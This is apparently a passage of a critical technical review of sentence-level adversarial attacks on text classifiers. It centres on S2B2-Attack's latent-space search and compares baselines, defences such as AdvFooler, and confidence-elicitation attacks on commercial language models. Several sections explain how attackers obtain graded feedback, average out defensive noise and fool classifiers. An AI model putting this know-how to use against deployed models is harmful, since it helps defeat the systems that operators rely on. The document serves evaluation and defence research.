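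The Yelp results do not fit Moraffah and Liu's reading of the table as a ranking by feedback, in which attacks that use labels beat blind attacks and attacks that use probabilities beat both. On Yelp, the GAN attack did worse than both blind attacks against every victim classifier, and MAYA-decision beat SCPN by at most 1.6 points.

The reported results do not include the number of texts attacked or the variation between runs. With 1,000 texts, S2B2-Attack's 6-point lead over MAYA-score on AG News would be roughly three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 texts, the lead would be about equal to its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

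They also don't say whether the similarity scores are cosine or angular. An angular score below 0.5 would mean that the vectors of the original and the rewrite pointed in broadly opposite directions, so averages such as 0.39 are probably cosines.

### Fluency and grammar

Moraffah and Liu measured fluency by perplexity under GPT-2, and grammar by the increase in errors over the original texts, using the grammar checker LanguageTool. They give no unit for the increase. Lower is better in every column. All the rewrites come from attacks on BERT.

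| Attack | Perplexity, IMDB | Perplexity, Yelp | Error increase, IMDB | Error increase, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2B2-Attack | 98.6 | 109.8 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| MAYA-score | 116.4 | 162.1 | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| MAYA-decision | 121.9 | 171.3 | 1.83 | 2.29 |
| GAN | 136.9 | 175.2 | 2.98 | 3.22 |
| SCPN | 164.9 | 186.3 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| SynPG | 238.2 | 264.8 | 4.61 | 4.91 |

The paper attributes S2B2-Attack's lead to its decoder, a language model fine-tuned on the same kind of text. But the decoder is a version of GPT-2, and the perplexity scores also come from GPT-2, which tends to assign high probabilities to wording that another GPT-2 has chosen. This may account for part of the lead in perplexity. S2B2-Attack also has the best grammar scores, which this match does not affect.

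The grammar scores for MAYA are also odd because Chen and colleagues designed it to discard any paraphrase with more grammar errors than the original, so its rewrites should show no increase. Chen and colleagues also ran SCPN on AG News and, with the same checker, found 35% fewer errors in its rewrites than in the originals. The datasets differ, but the two papers report changes in opposite directions.

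### Crossing the search spaces with the search methods

The six attacks differ in both their candidates and their feedback, so the main comparison cannot show which of the two matters. Moraffah and Liu therefore ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. They attacked BERT using each search space with up to four search methods. They used NES only with the learned distribution because they consider the other two spaces discrete.

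| Search method | Distribution, AG News | GAN, AG News | Paraphrases, AG News | Distribution, IMDB | GAN, IMDB | Paraphrases, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 69.1% | 62.9% | 63.4% | 40.1% | 38.9% | 38.2% |
| Labels | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 45.9% | 44.6% | 42.9% |
| Selection by probability | 77.3% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 52.3% | 57.4% | 54.7% |
| NES | 81.2% | – | – | 62.2% | – | – |

On AG News, selecting candidates by probability instead of using no feedback added 8 to 12 points within each space. When all three spaces used selection by probability, the best and worst were only about 4 points apart. Feedback therefore seems to matter more than the source of the candidates, at least among these three.

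The IMDB results support the same conclusion more strongly. Feedback added 12 to 18 points, while the spaces differed by about 5. The order of the spaces also reversed with selection by probability, so that the GAN came first, paraphrases second and the learned distribution last. The learned distribution came first only with NES, which added another 10 points.

The GAN's figure is uncertain because the paper prints it as "0.57.4", which most naturally reads as 57.4%. The reversal does not depend entirely on this figure, since paraphrases still beat the learned distribution by 2.4 points, but that gap could be due to chance unless the sample was large.

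The learned-distribution attack achieved most of its success without any search. Its blind version reached 69.1% on AG News, which is 85% of the full attack's success rate, and 40.1% on IMDB, which is 64%. BERT's prediction changed for more than two thirds of the news items that the VAE rewrote without guidance. Either BERT is very sensitive to harmless rewording, or many of these rewrites no longer belong to the original topic.

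### The similarity penalty

Moraffah and Liu tested S2B2-Attack against RoBERTa with five values of $\lambda$, the weight of the BERTScore penalty in the attack's loss, ranging from 0 to 2. As $\lambda$ rose, the success rate fell and the USE similarity rose. They do not say whether they chose their preferred values, 0.5 and 1, on the same texts they used for the final results.

With an attack like this, an attacker who cares little about similarity can therefore lower $\lambda$ and report a higher success rate. This cannot explain S2B2-Attack's lead in the main comparison, because it came first on both success rate and similarity.

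Moraffah and Liu state that they left explicit similarity constraints out of the ablation to make the comparison fair. But the NES results are identical to those of the full attack, even to the fourth decimal place of the similarity scores (0.7210 on AG News and 0.6493 on IMDB). The full attack includes the similarity penalty, so the NES row almost certainly does too. Judging by the sweep, removing the penalty should raise the success rate and lower the similarity. The ablation therefore probably understates how much NES adds to success, and the apparent gain in similarity from NES may come from the penalty.

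### A generator that changes between rows

The paraphrase columns have a more serious problem. Moraffah and Liu say that all the paraphrases in the ablation come from MAYA's method, and the figures for selection by probability do match MAYA-score's in the main comparison. But the blind figures are identical to SCPN's, for both success and similarity on both datasets. SCPN is a different paraphraser, so the gains of 12 points on AG News and 16.5 on IMDB reflect both the feedback and the change of paraphraser.

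The ablation's row for labels gives 68.1% on AG News and 42.9% on IMDB, lower than the 71.3% and 49.8% that MAYA-decision reached in the main comparison. An attacker who receives probabilities instead of labels gains 7.1 points on AG News and 11.8 on IMDB by the ablation's figures, but only 3.9 and 4.9 when measured against MAYA-decision. The better estimate for paraphrases is probably the 3.5 to 6.7 points by which MAYA-score beat MAYA-decision across all three classifiers and all three datasets.

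The generator does not change this way in the other two spaces, and feedback helped in both. But Moraffah and Liu do not say how many candidates each search could try. NES submits up to 1,000 texts. If selection by probability chose from only 20, some of NES's advantage would come from the extra attempts.

### Why the similarity scores differ

The ablation also gives a similarity score for each combination.

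| Search method | Distribution, AG News | GAN, AG News | Paraphrases, AG News | Distribution, IMDB | GAN, IMDB | Paraphrases, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Labels | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Selection by probability | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| NES | 0.72 | – | – | 0.65 | – | – |

The learned distribution ranked first with every search method, followed by the GAN and then paraphrases. Moraffah and Liu attribute paraphrases' low scores to preset syntax, and the gap between the GAN and the VAE to the instability of GANs. They take the GAN's lead over paraphrases as evidence that small moves in a latent space can preserve meaning.

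The first explanation fits most of the paper's own results on IMDB but not those on AG News. If preset templates lower similarity, SCPN, which uses them, should have a lower similarity than MAYA, which does not. On IMDB it did in five of the six comparisons, but on AG News it had a higher similarity than both versions of MAYA against all three classifiers. Templates may lower similarity somewhat, but something else must lower MAYA's scores on AG News.

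The VAE's advantage has at least two parts. Without any search, its rewrites scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the GAN's. On IMDB, the score rose further, from 0.56 with selection by probability to 0.65 with NES, the step where the penalty seems to take effect. The gap without search could reflect a better latent space, as Moraffah and Liu believe, or differences in what each generator had learned to write.

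### Where the baselines came from

Moraffah and Liu used the original researchers' code for MAYA and SynPG, and OpenAttack's implementations and pre-trained weights for SCPN and the GAN attack. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) built *OpenAttack*, a toolkit of 15 attacks, partly because TextAttack's stricter framework could not accommodate sentence-level attacks. OpenAttack includes three sentence-level attacks: SCPN, the GAN attack and SEA, a rule-based version of Ribeiro and colleagues' method. Researchers still use both toolkits. For example, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) selected attacks from both for an entry in a competition to fool classifiers.

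The OpenAttack toolkit's list of downloadable files, *AttackAssist*, contains two GANs, one trained on SNLI and the other on SST-2. Neither was trained on AG News, Yelp or full IMDB reviews.

The two GANs also come with different attacks. OpenAttack's published source code uses the SST-2 version by default. This version encodes the text with some noise, decodes it once and submits the result. It never searches the GAN's latent space, because it uses neither the inverter nor the generator. It reads about the first 100 words of a text, leaves out words outside the model's vocabulary, and drops everything after the first full stop in the output. In a comment beside the decoding step, a programmer warns that something may be wrong there.

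The SNLI version does search, trying ten random points near the original and doubling the range after each failure, for up to six rounds. But it keeps only the first nine words of the input, because the model was trained on very short sentences. AG News items average nearly 40 words, and IMDB reviews are far longer.

Moraffah and Liu do not say which version they used. The default makes only one attempt, so it could not have produced separate results for blind search, labels and selection by probability. They must have used the SNLI version, run the default repeatedly or written their own search. None of these fully explains the scores, because a similarity of 0.51 on IMDB is surprisingly high if the rewrite is at most one sentence and the original is a long review.

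SCPN also had difficulties. By default it uses ten hand-picked templates, which OpenAttack's *Attackers API* lists. One specifies a question, one a bare noun phrase and one a sentence fragment. All ten describe a single sentence, so none suits a review of a dozen sentences. SCPN's weights are presumably those that Iyyer and colleagues trained on ParaNMT-50M, a general collection of sentence pairs.

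OpenAttack's SCPN isn't quite blind either, because it checks the victim's label for each paraphrase. Zeng and colleagues counted an average of 11 queries per text, presumably one for each template and one for the original.

OPTIMUS, by contrast, had been fine-tuned on the training set of each dataset. This alone could make its output more fluent and more similar to the originals, even if a VAE has no advantage of its own. Comparing the search spaces would require fine-tuning all the generators on the same texts, or none of them. The test instead compares S2B2-Attack with off-the-shelf versions of other attacks, which is useful to someone choosing a tool but less informative about where candidates should come from.

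### The same attacks in other experiments

Several groups have used SCPN and the GAN attack as baselines, so those groups' results provide a check. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared both with their own attack in *Mind the Style of Text!*. The table gives success rates against BERT.

| Experiment | Dataset | SCPN | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | SST-2 | 68% | 41% |
| Qi and colleagues | SST-2 | 52.8% | 26.4% |
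| Chen and colleagues | SST-2 | 52.7% | – |
| Qi and colleagues | AG News | 33.0% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | AG News | 52.5% | – |
| Moraffah and Liu | AG News | 63.4% | 70.2% |

SCPN's success rate on AG News ranges from 33.0% to 63.4% across papers, although the attack, dataset and type of classifier are nominally the same. This 30-point range exceeds the 18-point gap between the best and worst of the six attacks on AG News in the direct comparison. Differences in templates, filters, sampled texts or the training of the victim could all contribute, so comparing success rates across these papers would be unwise.

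Comparisons within a single experiment are safer, but the ranking differs between experiments. SCPN beat the GAN attack in both experiments on SST-2, where the GAN had been trained on similar text. In Moraffah and Liu's tests, the GAN attack beat SCPN on AG News and IMDB, even though these datasets should have been less like its training text.

The similarity scores also conflict. Zeng and colleagues attacked 1,000 SST-2 sentences, with at most 500 queries each, and measured an average USE similarity of 0.56 for SCPN and 0.26 for the GAN. This contradicts the idea that a GAN's latent space preserves meaning better than preset syntax, or at least shows that the result depends on the implementation. In the same test, SEA's replacement rules had a similarity of 0.90 but fooled BERT only 12% of the time. The direct comparison includes no such cautious attack. TextFooler, which replaces single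 words, had a 90% success rate with a similarity of 0.87, so a high success rate does not require the low similarity typical of sentence-level attacks.

Fluency scores also vary widely between experiments. The GAN's rewrites of SST-2 sentences had an average perplexity of 512 in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues and 4,644 in the one by Qi and colleagues.

StyleAdv, the paraphrase attack that Qi and colleagues propose, rewrites a text in five styles (Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics) and submits the results to the classifier. If several change the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it can generate new versions and try again. Like SCPN, it needs only the classifier's labels.

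| Dataset | SCPN | StyleAdv |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| Hate speech | 6.6% | 51.3% |
| AG News | 33.0% | 58.4% |

StyleAdv led by 25 to 45 points, though some of that lead may come from its extra attempts. In Moraffah and Liu's ablation, the search spaces differed by at most about 7 points under the same search method. One generator therefore cannot represent paraphrases as a whole. Moraffah and Liu did not test StyleAdv, but MAYA includes the same style-transfer model among its three paraphrasers.

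They also made MAYA easier to beat by restricting it to sentence-level changes. The full version, which can also replace single words, reached a 93.1% success rate on AG News in tests by Chen and colleagues. A version with a trained agent, which received only labels, reached 80.6% with 65 queries. S2B2-Attack reached 81.2% with up to 1,000 queries and full access to the probabilities. These figures come from different experiments and can't be used to rank the attacks, but an attacker who only wants to change the label has little reason to avoid word-level edits.

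No one seems to have published an independent replication of S2B2-Attack. Moraffah and Liu published the paper in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, and promised in it to release their code on acceptance. In August 2025, the technology-licensing organisation Skysong Innovations advertised the method and listed Moraffah and Liu as the inventors.

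## Whether only a continuous space can use the classifier's probabilities

Moraffah and Liu did not try NES with GANs or paraphrases because they consider these search spaces discrete. They argue that a GAN or a paraphraser produces candidates "with undefined relationships", so the classifier's probabilities can show which candidate is best but not where to look for a better one. In a continuous space, the probabilities could also guide the step from one candidate to the next. (The sentence that explains the missing results calls the two spaces "not discrete", but the rest of the paper makes clear that this is a slip.)

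This is their main argument for using a VAE. If they are wrong, NES might improve attacks in the other spaces too.

### Paraphrases: a fixed list and a generator

The claim is correct for a fixed list of paraphrases. If SCPN's quotation template lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.60, the attacker learns nothing about the question template, and there is no template halfway between the two.

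An attacker could still run a search like NES on such a list. Give each template $k$ an adjustable weight $\theta_k$, and choose templates at random with probabilities $p_k = e^{\theta_k} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. If $L_k$ is the loss of the paraphrase from template $k$, the average loss and its gradient are

$$J = \sum_k p_k L_k, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k\,(L_k - J).$$

The classifier's probabilities guide the continuous weights, but the updates only shift weight towards templates with below-average losses. After ten queries, the attacker knows all ten losses and can pick the template with the lowest. Continuous parameters therefore help only if the score of one candidate also gives information about candidates the attacker has not tried.

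A paraphraser with trainable weights meets this condition because all its sentences depend on the same weights, so a reward for one sentence changes how it writes the others. MAYA nearly meets it without any continuous space, because it uses the probabilities to choose which sentence to rewrite next. Moraffah and Liu leave out this step when they describe MAYA as only choosing from a set of sentences.

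### What separates a GAN from a VAE

The claim is harder to defend for GANs. Zhao, Dua and Singh say they search in a "dense and continuous" representation of the data. Their attack shifts a latent vector, as S2B2-Attack does, and they note that a VAE could replace the GAN.

They rule out gradient-based search because the classifier is a black box and text is discrete. But NES needs only a vector to change and a loss to measure, and the vector can come from a GAN's latent space just as it can from a VAE's. No one seems to have published a test of NES in a text GAN's latent space, but nothing in principle prevents it.

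The attacker would have to adjust the settings. In 100 dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves a point by about $10\sigma$, so the GAN attack's average distances of 0.12 to 0.26 suggest a $\sigma$ of about 0.01 to 0.03, far below the 1 that S2B2-Attack uses.

A VAE's decoder also jumps from one wording to another, so its output isn't continuous either. NES smooths out these jumps by averaging the loss, but the average has a useful slope only if texts in one direction tend to have lower losses than texts in the opposite direction.

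A rough calculation illustrates the effect in a space with 100 dimensions and 20 samples per round, where the average loss is subtracted from each sample's loss. If the loss were linear, the estimated gradient would typically point about 66° away from the true one. If a linear function explained only a tenth of the variation in the losses, the angle would be about 82°, and 90° would mean no information. Repeated rounds average out some of the error, but with an irregular decoder the search could use up its query budget before making progress.

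Moraffah and Liu's other argument, that GANs are unstable, is therefore more relevant than the one about discreteness. It is still incomplete, because a GAN that was unstable during training may have a regular decoder afterwards. Shen and colleagues' finding that ARAE rarely places similarly worded sentences close together is more direct evidence. It suggests that NES would work poorly with ARAE, but not necessarily with other GANs.

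Researchers who use sentence vectors for other purposes also treat smoothness as something to test. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026), which reconstructs sentences from recordings of brain activity, requires an embedding space in which vectors near the target decode to text with a similar meaning. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) added noise to the sentence vectors of a reasoning model. Performance fell faster on mathematics problems, where exact numbers matter, and the noise did less harm when the model decoded each vector into words and encoded those words again before continuing.

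### SPARTA: the same kind of search in an ordinary autoencoder

*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best new evidence. Its attack learns a Gaussian distribution around a sentence's vector, much as S2B2-Attack does, but in the latent space of an autoencoder that is neither a VAE nor a GAN.

The victims are segmentation models rather than text classifiers. They receive an image and a question such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" and mark the pixels that show the answer. The attacker wants a paraphrase that makes the model mark the wrong pixels. The measure of success is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the marked and correct regions divided by the total area they cover. IoU can take any value from 0 to 1, so it gives the attacker graded feedback, as a class probability would.

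The autoencoder is *SONAR* (2023), which converts sentences in 200 languages into vectors and back. It grew out of a translation system. Its decoder is trained to translate a sentence from its vector and to reproduce the original, even when the input was damaged. Training on damaged inputs resembles the remedy that Shen and colleagues proposed for text autoencoders. Training also pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, which should make the vector depend more on meaning than on wording. According to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), the vectors have 1,024 numbers, although Zinkovich and colleagues give 768.

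SPARTA starts with the mean $\mu$ at the original vector $z_0$. In each round, it draws 32 vectors, decodes them, submits the texts with the image and gives each a reward of minus the IoU. It then updates the mean and, unlike S2B2-Attack, the spread of the Gaussian by proximal policy optimisation, the method behind TPRL's training. With $A_i$ for how much better than expected sample $i$ did, and $\rho_i$ for the ratio of its probability density under the new Gaussian to that under the old one, the update maximises the average of

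$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_i\big).$$

The clipping removes any benefit from changing a sample's density by more than 20% in the direction its reward favours. Without clipping, the first step from a new batch would follow the same kind of gradient estimate as NES. A penalty of $50{,}000\,\|\mu - z_0\|^2$ keeps the mean near the original. A shift of 0.01 adds 5 to the loss.

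The table gives success rates averaged over six versions of three segmentation models, with 300 examples from each of two datasets. A rewrite succeeds if it lowers the IoU by at least 10% relative to the original query and passes automatic checks for a valid paraphrase.

| Attack | LLMSeg-40k | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | 38.8% | 32.3% |
| PAIR: a language model revises its paraphrase after seeing the IoU | 22.4% | 24.5% |
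| One paraphrase from the same language model, without feedback | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| GBDA, adapted to segmentation, with access to gradients | 5.5% | 8.3% |

SPARTA succeeded more often than PAIR against all six models on LLMSeg-40k and against five of the six on ReasonSeg. The exception was LISA++, against which PAIR succeeded 31.8% of the time and SPARTA 23.1%.

These results weaken the case that only a VAE provides a suitable space, because SONAR has no KL penalty and places each sentence at a single point. They don't show how much the learning contributes, because the comparison has no run that draws the same number of samples around the original vector without moving the Gaussian. SPARTA also gets far more attempts than PAIR. Zinkovich and colleagues say that PAIR's ten revisions match SPARTA's number of iterations, but they list SPARTA's settings as 100 iterations of 32 samples each.

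The checks for valid paraphrases are imperfect too. A language model must give the rewrite the top score of 5, the capitalisation and final punctuation must stay the same, and the sentence vectors must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.825. When Zinkovich and colleagues compared these checks with their own labels for 310 pairs, about a third of the accepted rewrites were not valid. The attack has no such checks, and the researchers acknowledge that some of its sentences sound unnatural.

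They also found that SONAR reproduced ReasonSeg queries much more accurately than a graph-based VAE did, with a BLEU score (a measure of shared word sequences, with a maximum of 1) of 0.72 against 0.22. Neither model had trained on those queries. In SONAR's latent space, paraphrases of the same query formed clusters about as distinct as those of CLIP, a model known for well-organised vectors, although the clusters became less distinct for longer sentences. This shows that paraphrases have nearby vectors, but it does not show that nearby vectors decode to paraphrases, which is what an attacker needs.

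One coordinate was almost linearly related to sentence length, with a correlation of −0.96, while the correlations for randomly chosen coordinates averaged 0.20 in absolute value. Moving along that coordinate would presumably change the sentence's length gradually, and a guided search can use that kind of regularity. But a sentence's length is different from its meaning, and the other coordinates may behave less regularly.

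*Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), a successor, freezes the encoder and then trains the decoder further to suit it. An attacker could make the decoder more regular with a similar step, for instance by training it on slightly displaced vectors.

### What a guided search costs

Using probabilities to guide a search takes many more queries than trying a short list.

| Attack | Feedback | Queries per text |
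|---|---|---|
| SCPN | none, or labels to check the results | 10 |
| MAYA, with word changes | probabilities | 71 to 203 on average |
| S2B2-Attack | probabilities | up to 1,000 |
| GAN, iterative search | labels | 100 per ring, or roughly 1,200 to 2,600 at the average distances found |
| SPARTA | IoU | 3,200 |

The GAN attack's hybrid search needs fewer queries than its iterative search, but for images Zhao, Dua and Singh drew 5,000 samples per ring instead of 100.

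Moraffah and Liu argue that S2B2-Attack's query budget is comparable to those of word-level attacks on IMDB, and that defences that count queries would therefore miss it, as they miss those attacks. But word-level attacks need fewer queries for shorter texts, while S2B2-Attack has the same budget for a news item as for a long review. In tests by Chen and colleagues, TextFooler, a word-level attack, averaged 216 queries on AG News.

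Probabilities help an attacker most when many queries are allowed. Ten queries cover only half a round of NES, so an attacker limited to ten may do better by trying ten varied paraphrases. In the ablation, NES beat simple selection by 4 to 10 points, but with a limit of 1,000 queries per text.

### When the classifier blurs its scores

A guided search also depends on accurate scores, and the classifier's operator can make them less accurate. AdvFooler, the defence in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to the classifier's internal vectors for every query. The operator chooses the highest noise level that lowers accuracy on unaltered text by at most about one percentage point.

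Suppose an attacker compares texts $x$ and $x'$. If the noise has variance $\nu$ and enters at one layer, the measured difference in their scores is approximately the true difference plus a Gaussian error with variance

$$\nu\left(\|\nabla_{h(x)}\, g\|^2 + \|\nabla_{h(x')}\, g\|^2\right),$$

where $h$ gives the internal vector at that layer and $g$ is the rest of the network. The error is largest where small internal changes have a large effect on the score. If one paraphrase truly lowers the probability by 0.20 and another by 0.18, an error of 0.03 can easily reverse their order.

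Against a BERT classifier on AG News, AdvFooler reduced MAYA's success rate from 94.8% to 77.5% and raised its average number of queries from 173 to 199. Another defence, which moves the internal vector back towards those of ordinary texts, reduced the success rate more, to 70.2%. MAYA still succeeded on most texts, as might be expected, since its candidates often work without careful selection.

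An attacker can average out the noise by repeating each query, but the repeats use up the query budget. With the same budget, averaging weakened TextFooler, and the classifier's accuracy under attack on AG News rose from 50.1% to 70.2%. With ten times the budget, the accuracy fell to 41.0%.

Noise also hinders attacks that ignore the probabilities. AdvFooler cut the success rate of a label-only word-level attack from 38.1% to between 15.4% and 5.7%, depending on the amount of noise. This attack starts from a heavily changed text and moves back towards the original until the label is about to revert. Its final text is therefore close to the boundary between labels, where noise easily changes the predicted label. The test counted a text as adversarial only if it fooled the classifier in at least three of five repeated queries.

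NES should be less affected by this kind of noise than a search that keeps only the best candidate, because it averages over 20 noisy samples. If the losses in a batch have a standard deviation of 1 and the defence adds an independent error of 0.3, the random error in the gradient estimate grows by only about 4%. This would be an advantage of learning a distribution, but there seems to be no published test of S2B2-Attack against AdvFooler.

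### When the classifier returns only text

Moraffah and Liu consider class probabilities the most common kind of feedback. But Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) write in *Confidence Elicitation* that the interfaces of commercial language models return generated text without probabilities. Their solution is to ask the model how confident it is.

The attacker first asks the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for SST-2 and AG News. In a second query, the attacker asks for the model's confidence in each guess, on a five-step scale from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess adds points to its label, more for higher confidence, and the attacker uses a label's share of the total points as its probability. If "positive" has 60 points and "negative" has 20, the attacker treats the probability of "positive" as 0.75. The attack then tries synonyms for up to five randomly chosen words and keeps each change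 that lowers this probability.

Formento and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. It succeeded more often than the best earlier label-only word substitution attack, used fewer queries, and produced sentences more similar to the originals. The method works even if the stated confidence is inexact, as long as it tends to fall when the model is closer to changing its answer. Attackers can also manipulate the stated confidence itself, and *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies such attacks.

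Language models can also return labels outside the permitted set. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Happy" when the permitted labels include "Joy" but not "Happy". A loss based on a fixed set of classes has no term for such an answer.

Their attack, TDOA, gets its probabilities from a substitute classifier that the attacker trains locally. The victim labels 50 texts, a clustering method sorts the texts and their labels into three broad groups, such as positive, neutral and negative, and the substitute learns to predict the group. The attack then replaces the words that matter most to the substitute, pushing each text towards the group farthest from it in meaning, and submits either one or five finished texts. The table gives success rates and, for elicited confidence, the average number of queries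 per text in brackets.

| Victim and dataset | Elicited confidence | TDOA, one query | TDOA, five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, emotions in tweets | 58.0% (17) | 40.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4.1, emotions in tweets | 60.3% (15) | 50.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o, film reviews in five classes | 55.6% (12) | 32.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1, film reviews in five classes | 66.8% (16) | 50.8% | 80.7% |

Older attacks that replace words using only the victim's labels succeeded on 23% to 36% of texts, with fewer than 30 queries per text. Graded feedback from the model's own statements or from a substitute therefore helped even when the victim returned no probabilities. TDOA's query counts leave out the 50 labelled texts, but these add little to the count per attack when spread over many attacks.

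The success rates are probably inflated, because Wang and colleagues count any change in the answer as a success, which would include a switch from "Joy" to "Happy" or from "negative" to "very negative". Both attacks also replace single words, so the results do not show whether elicited confidence could guide a search through whole sentences. Elicited confidence could supply the class scores that S2B2-Attack needs, but each candidate would take two queries, doubling the attack's budget to 2,000 queries per text.

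### An experiment that would settle the question

The direct test would run the same NES search in the latent spaces of a GAN, a VAE and a plain autoencoder. All three would need the same training texts, vectors of the same size and decoders of similar quality. The noise would need separate tuning in each space so that a typical displacement changes the text by the same amount.

Each space would also need a control that draws the same number of samples around the original without learning from the scores. NES uses the probabilities successfully only if it beats this control under the same similarity requirement. If NES beat the control in the GAN, the claim that GAN spaces are too discrete for NES would be wrong. If it beat the control only in the VAE, Moraffah and Liu would be right to prefer a VAE, but because of how its decoder behaves, not because a GAN's latent space is discrete.

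A preliminary experiment could measure the decoders without a victim classifier, by adding increasing amounts of noise and recording how quickly the meaning changes. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar check for SONAR, but with only ten random perturbations of one pair of sentences. Repeating it on thousands of sentences in all three spaces would show where NES is likely to find a useful gradient.

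## Whether the rewritten sentences keep their meaning

A rewrite that changes the classifier's label exposes an error only if the label should have stayed the same. Some researchers require the rewrite to mean the same as the original, while others require only that it have the same true label. Some also require it to read as though a person wrote it.

A rewrite can meet one standard and fail another. The first example below comes from S2B2-Attack and the others come from TextFooler. The judgments in the last three columns are based on a plain reading of the sentences, not on survey results.

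| Original | Rewrite | Same meaning | Same true label | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken wings of "bad" quality | wings of "mediocre" quality | no | yes | yes |
| "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" | roughly | yes | no |
| "always watchable yet hardly memorable" | "always watchable yet just memorable" | no | doubtful | doubtful |
| "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | no | no | no |

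Replacing "bad" with "mediocre" softens the wings review, but it still calls the wings tough, greasy and overpriced, so the classifier was wrong to label it positive. The "hardly memorable" film review is less clear. The classifier's prediction changed from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive, but the criticism depended on "hardly", so without that word the new label may be right.

A rewrite can keep a sentence's meaning and still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" can do this.

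The right standard depends on the purpose of the attack. A developer looking for errors in a sentiment classifier mainly needs the true label to stay the same. Someone spreading a false story also needs readers to believe it, which is why *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* treats unnatural rewrites as no real threat. Morris and colleagues mention the illegal distribution of PDFs as an exception, because people who download an altered copy know about the changes and don't mind them as long as the content survives.

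Sometimes the correct label is doubtful even for the original text. For example, S2B2-Attack rewrote an AG News item about women grilling fish in rowboats on Bangkok's canals, which the dataset labels as science and technology. The rewrite changed BERT's prediction to business, but many readers would have chosen neither label. A test of validity therefore needs people to label the originals as well as the rewrites.

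### Why similarity scores miss changes in meaning

Kassem and Saad point out that BERTScore rates "I bought an iPad" and "I bought a Laptop" as very similar. This happens because the score averages each token's best match. If the first three words matched perfectly and the two products had a cosine similarity of 0.8, recall would be 0.95. Giving rare words more weight, as S2B2-Attack does, helps only a little. Even if the product had 70% of the weight, recall would be 0.86.

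"iPad" and "laptop" have similar vectors because language models learn about a word from the contexts in which it appears, and people write about the two products in much the same way. "Good" and "bad" have similar vectors for the same reason. Scores that compare whole-sentence vectors have a related weakness, since two reviews of the same restaurant can score as similar because they share a topic, even if their opinions differ.

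Kassem and Saad's results on SST-2 show how far a similarity score can differ from human judgment. The scores below come from attacks on the smaller of their two BERT classifiers. The last column gives the share of sentences that human annotators found valid.

| Attack | Cosine similarity | Mutual implication | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAdv | 0.76 | 0.57 | 32.2% of 31 |
| SCPN | 0.73 | 0.73 | 51.5% of 33 |
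| TPRL | 0.67 | 0.86 | 72% of 36 |

The attacks' ranking by cosine similarity is the reverse of the annotators' ranking. The samples are small, so TPRL's lead over SCPN could be due to chance, but its 40-point lead over StyleAdv probably isn't.

This is partly because of how Kassem and Saad chose the rewrites. When several of StyleAdv's candidates fooled the classifier, they kept the one with the highest cosine similarity, measured with the same model that later produced the scores in the table. TPRL had been trained to optimise mutual implication. Each attack came first on the score it had optimised, so that score is not an independent check on the attack.

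Moraffah and Liu avoid the most direct form of this problem by penalising a low BERTScore during the attack and reporting USE similarity afterwards. But both scores can be high for sentences that share a topic but differ in meaning. USE similarity rose when they increased the penalty, which shows that the two scores move together, not that readers would find the meaning better preserved.

### Entailment in both directions

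Mutual implication, which is part of TPRL's reward, is a stricter test. Buying an iPad does not imply buying a laptop, so that pair fails. But Kassem and Saad weaken the test by averaging the probabilities that each sentence implies the other. Suppose "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" becomes "The acting is superb". The original implies the rewrite with a probability of, say, 0.98, but the rewrite implies the original with a probability of only 0.04. The average is 0.51, so the rewrite passes Kassem and Saad's 0.5 threshold for adding a rewrite to a classifier's training data, even though it omits the criticism. Using the lower probability instead of the average would reject the pair.

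The language-inference model is itself a text classifier and has the weaknesses that attacks exploit. In tests by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 94.5% of SNLI pairs. Training a paraphraser to score well on mutual implication may therefore teach it to exploit the inference model's mistakes.

Even a perfect test of implication would compare the facts that sentences report, not the attitudes they express. "Only three of the ten jokes are funny" and "As many as three of the ten jokes are funny" report the same number of funny jokes, but the first is a complaint and the second sounds like praise, so a sentiment classifier should treat them differently.

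### Human judgments of word substitutions

Morris and colleagues showed judges each original sentence beside its rewrite and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten judges rated each of 100 successful rewrites for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues propose a minimum of 4 ("agree").

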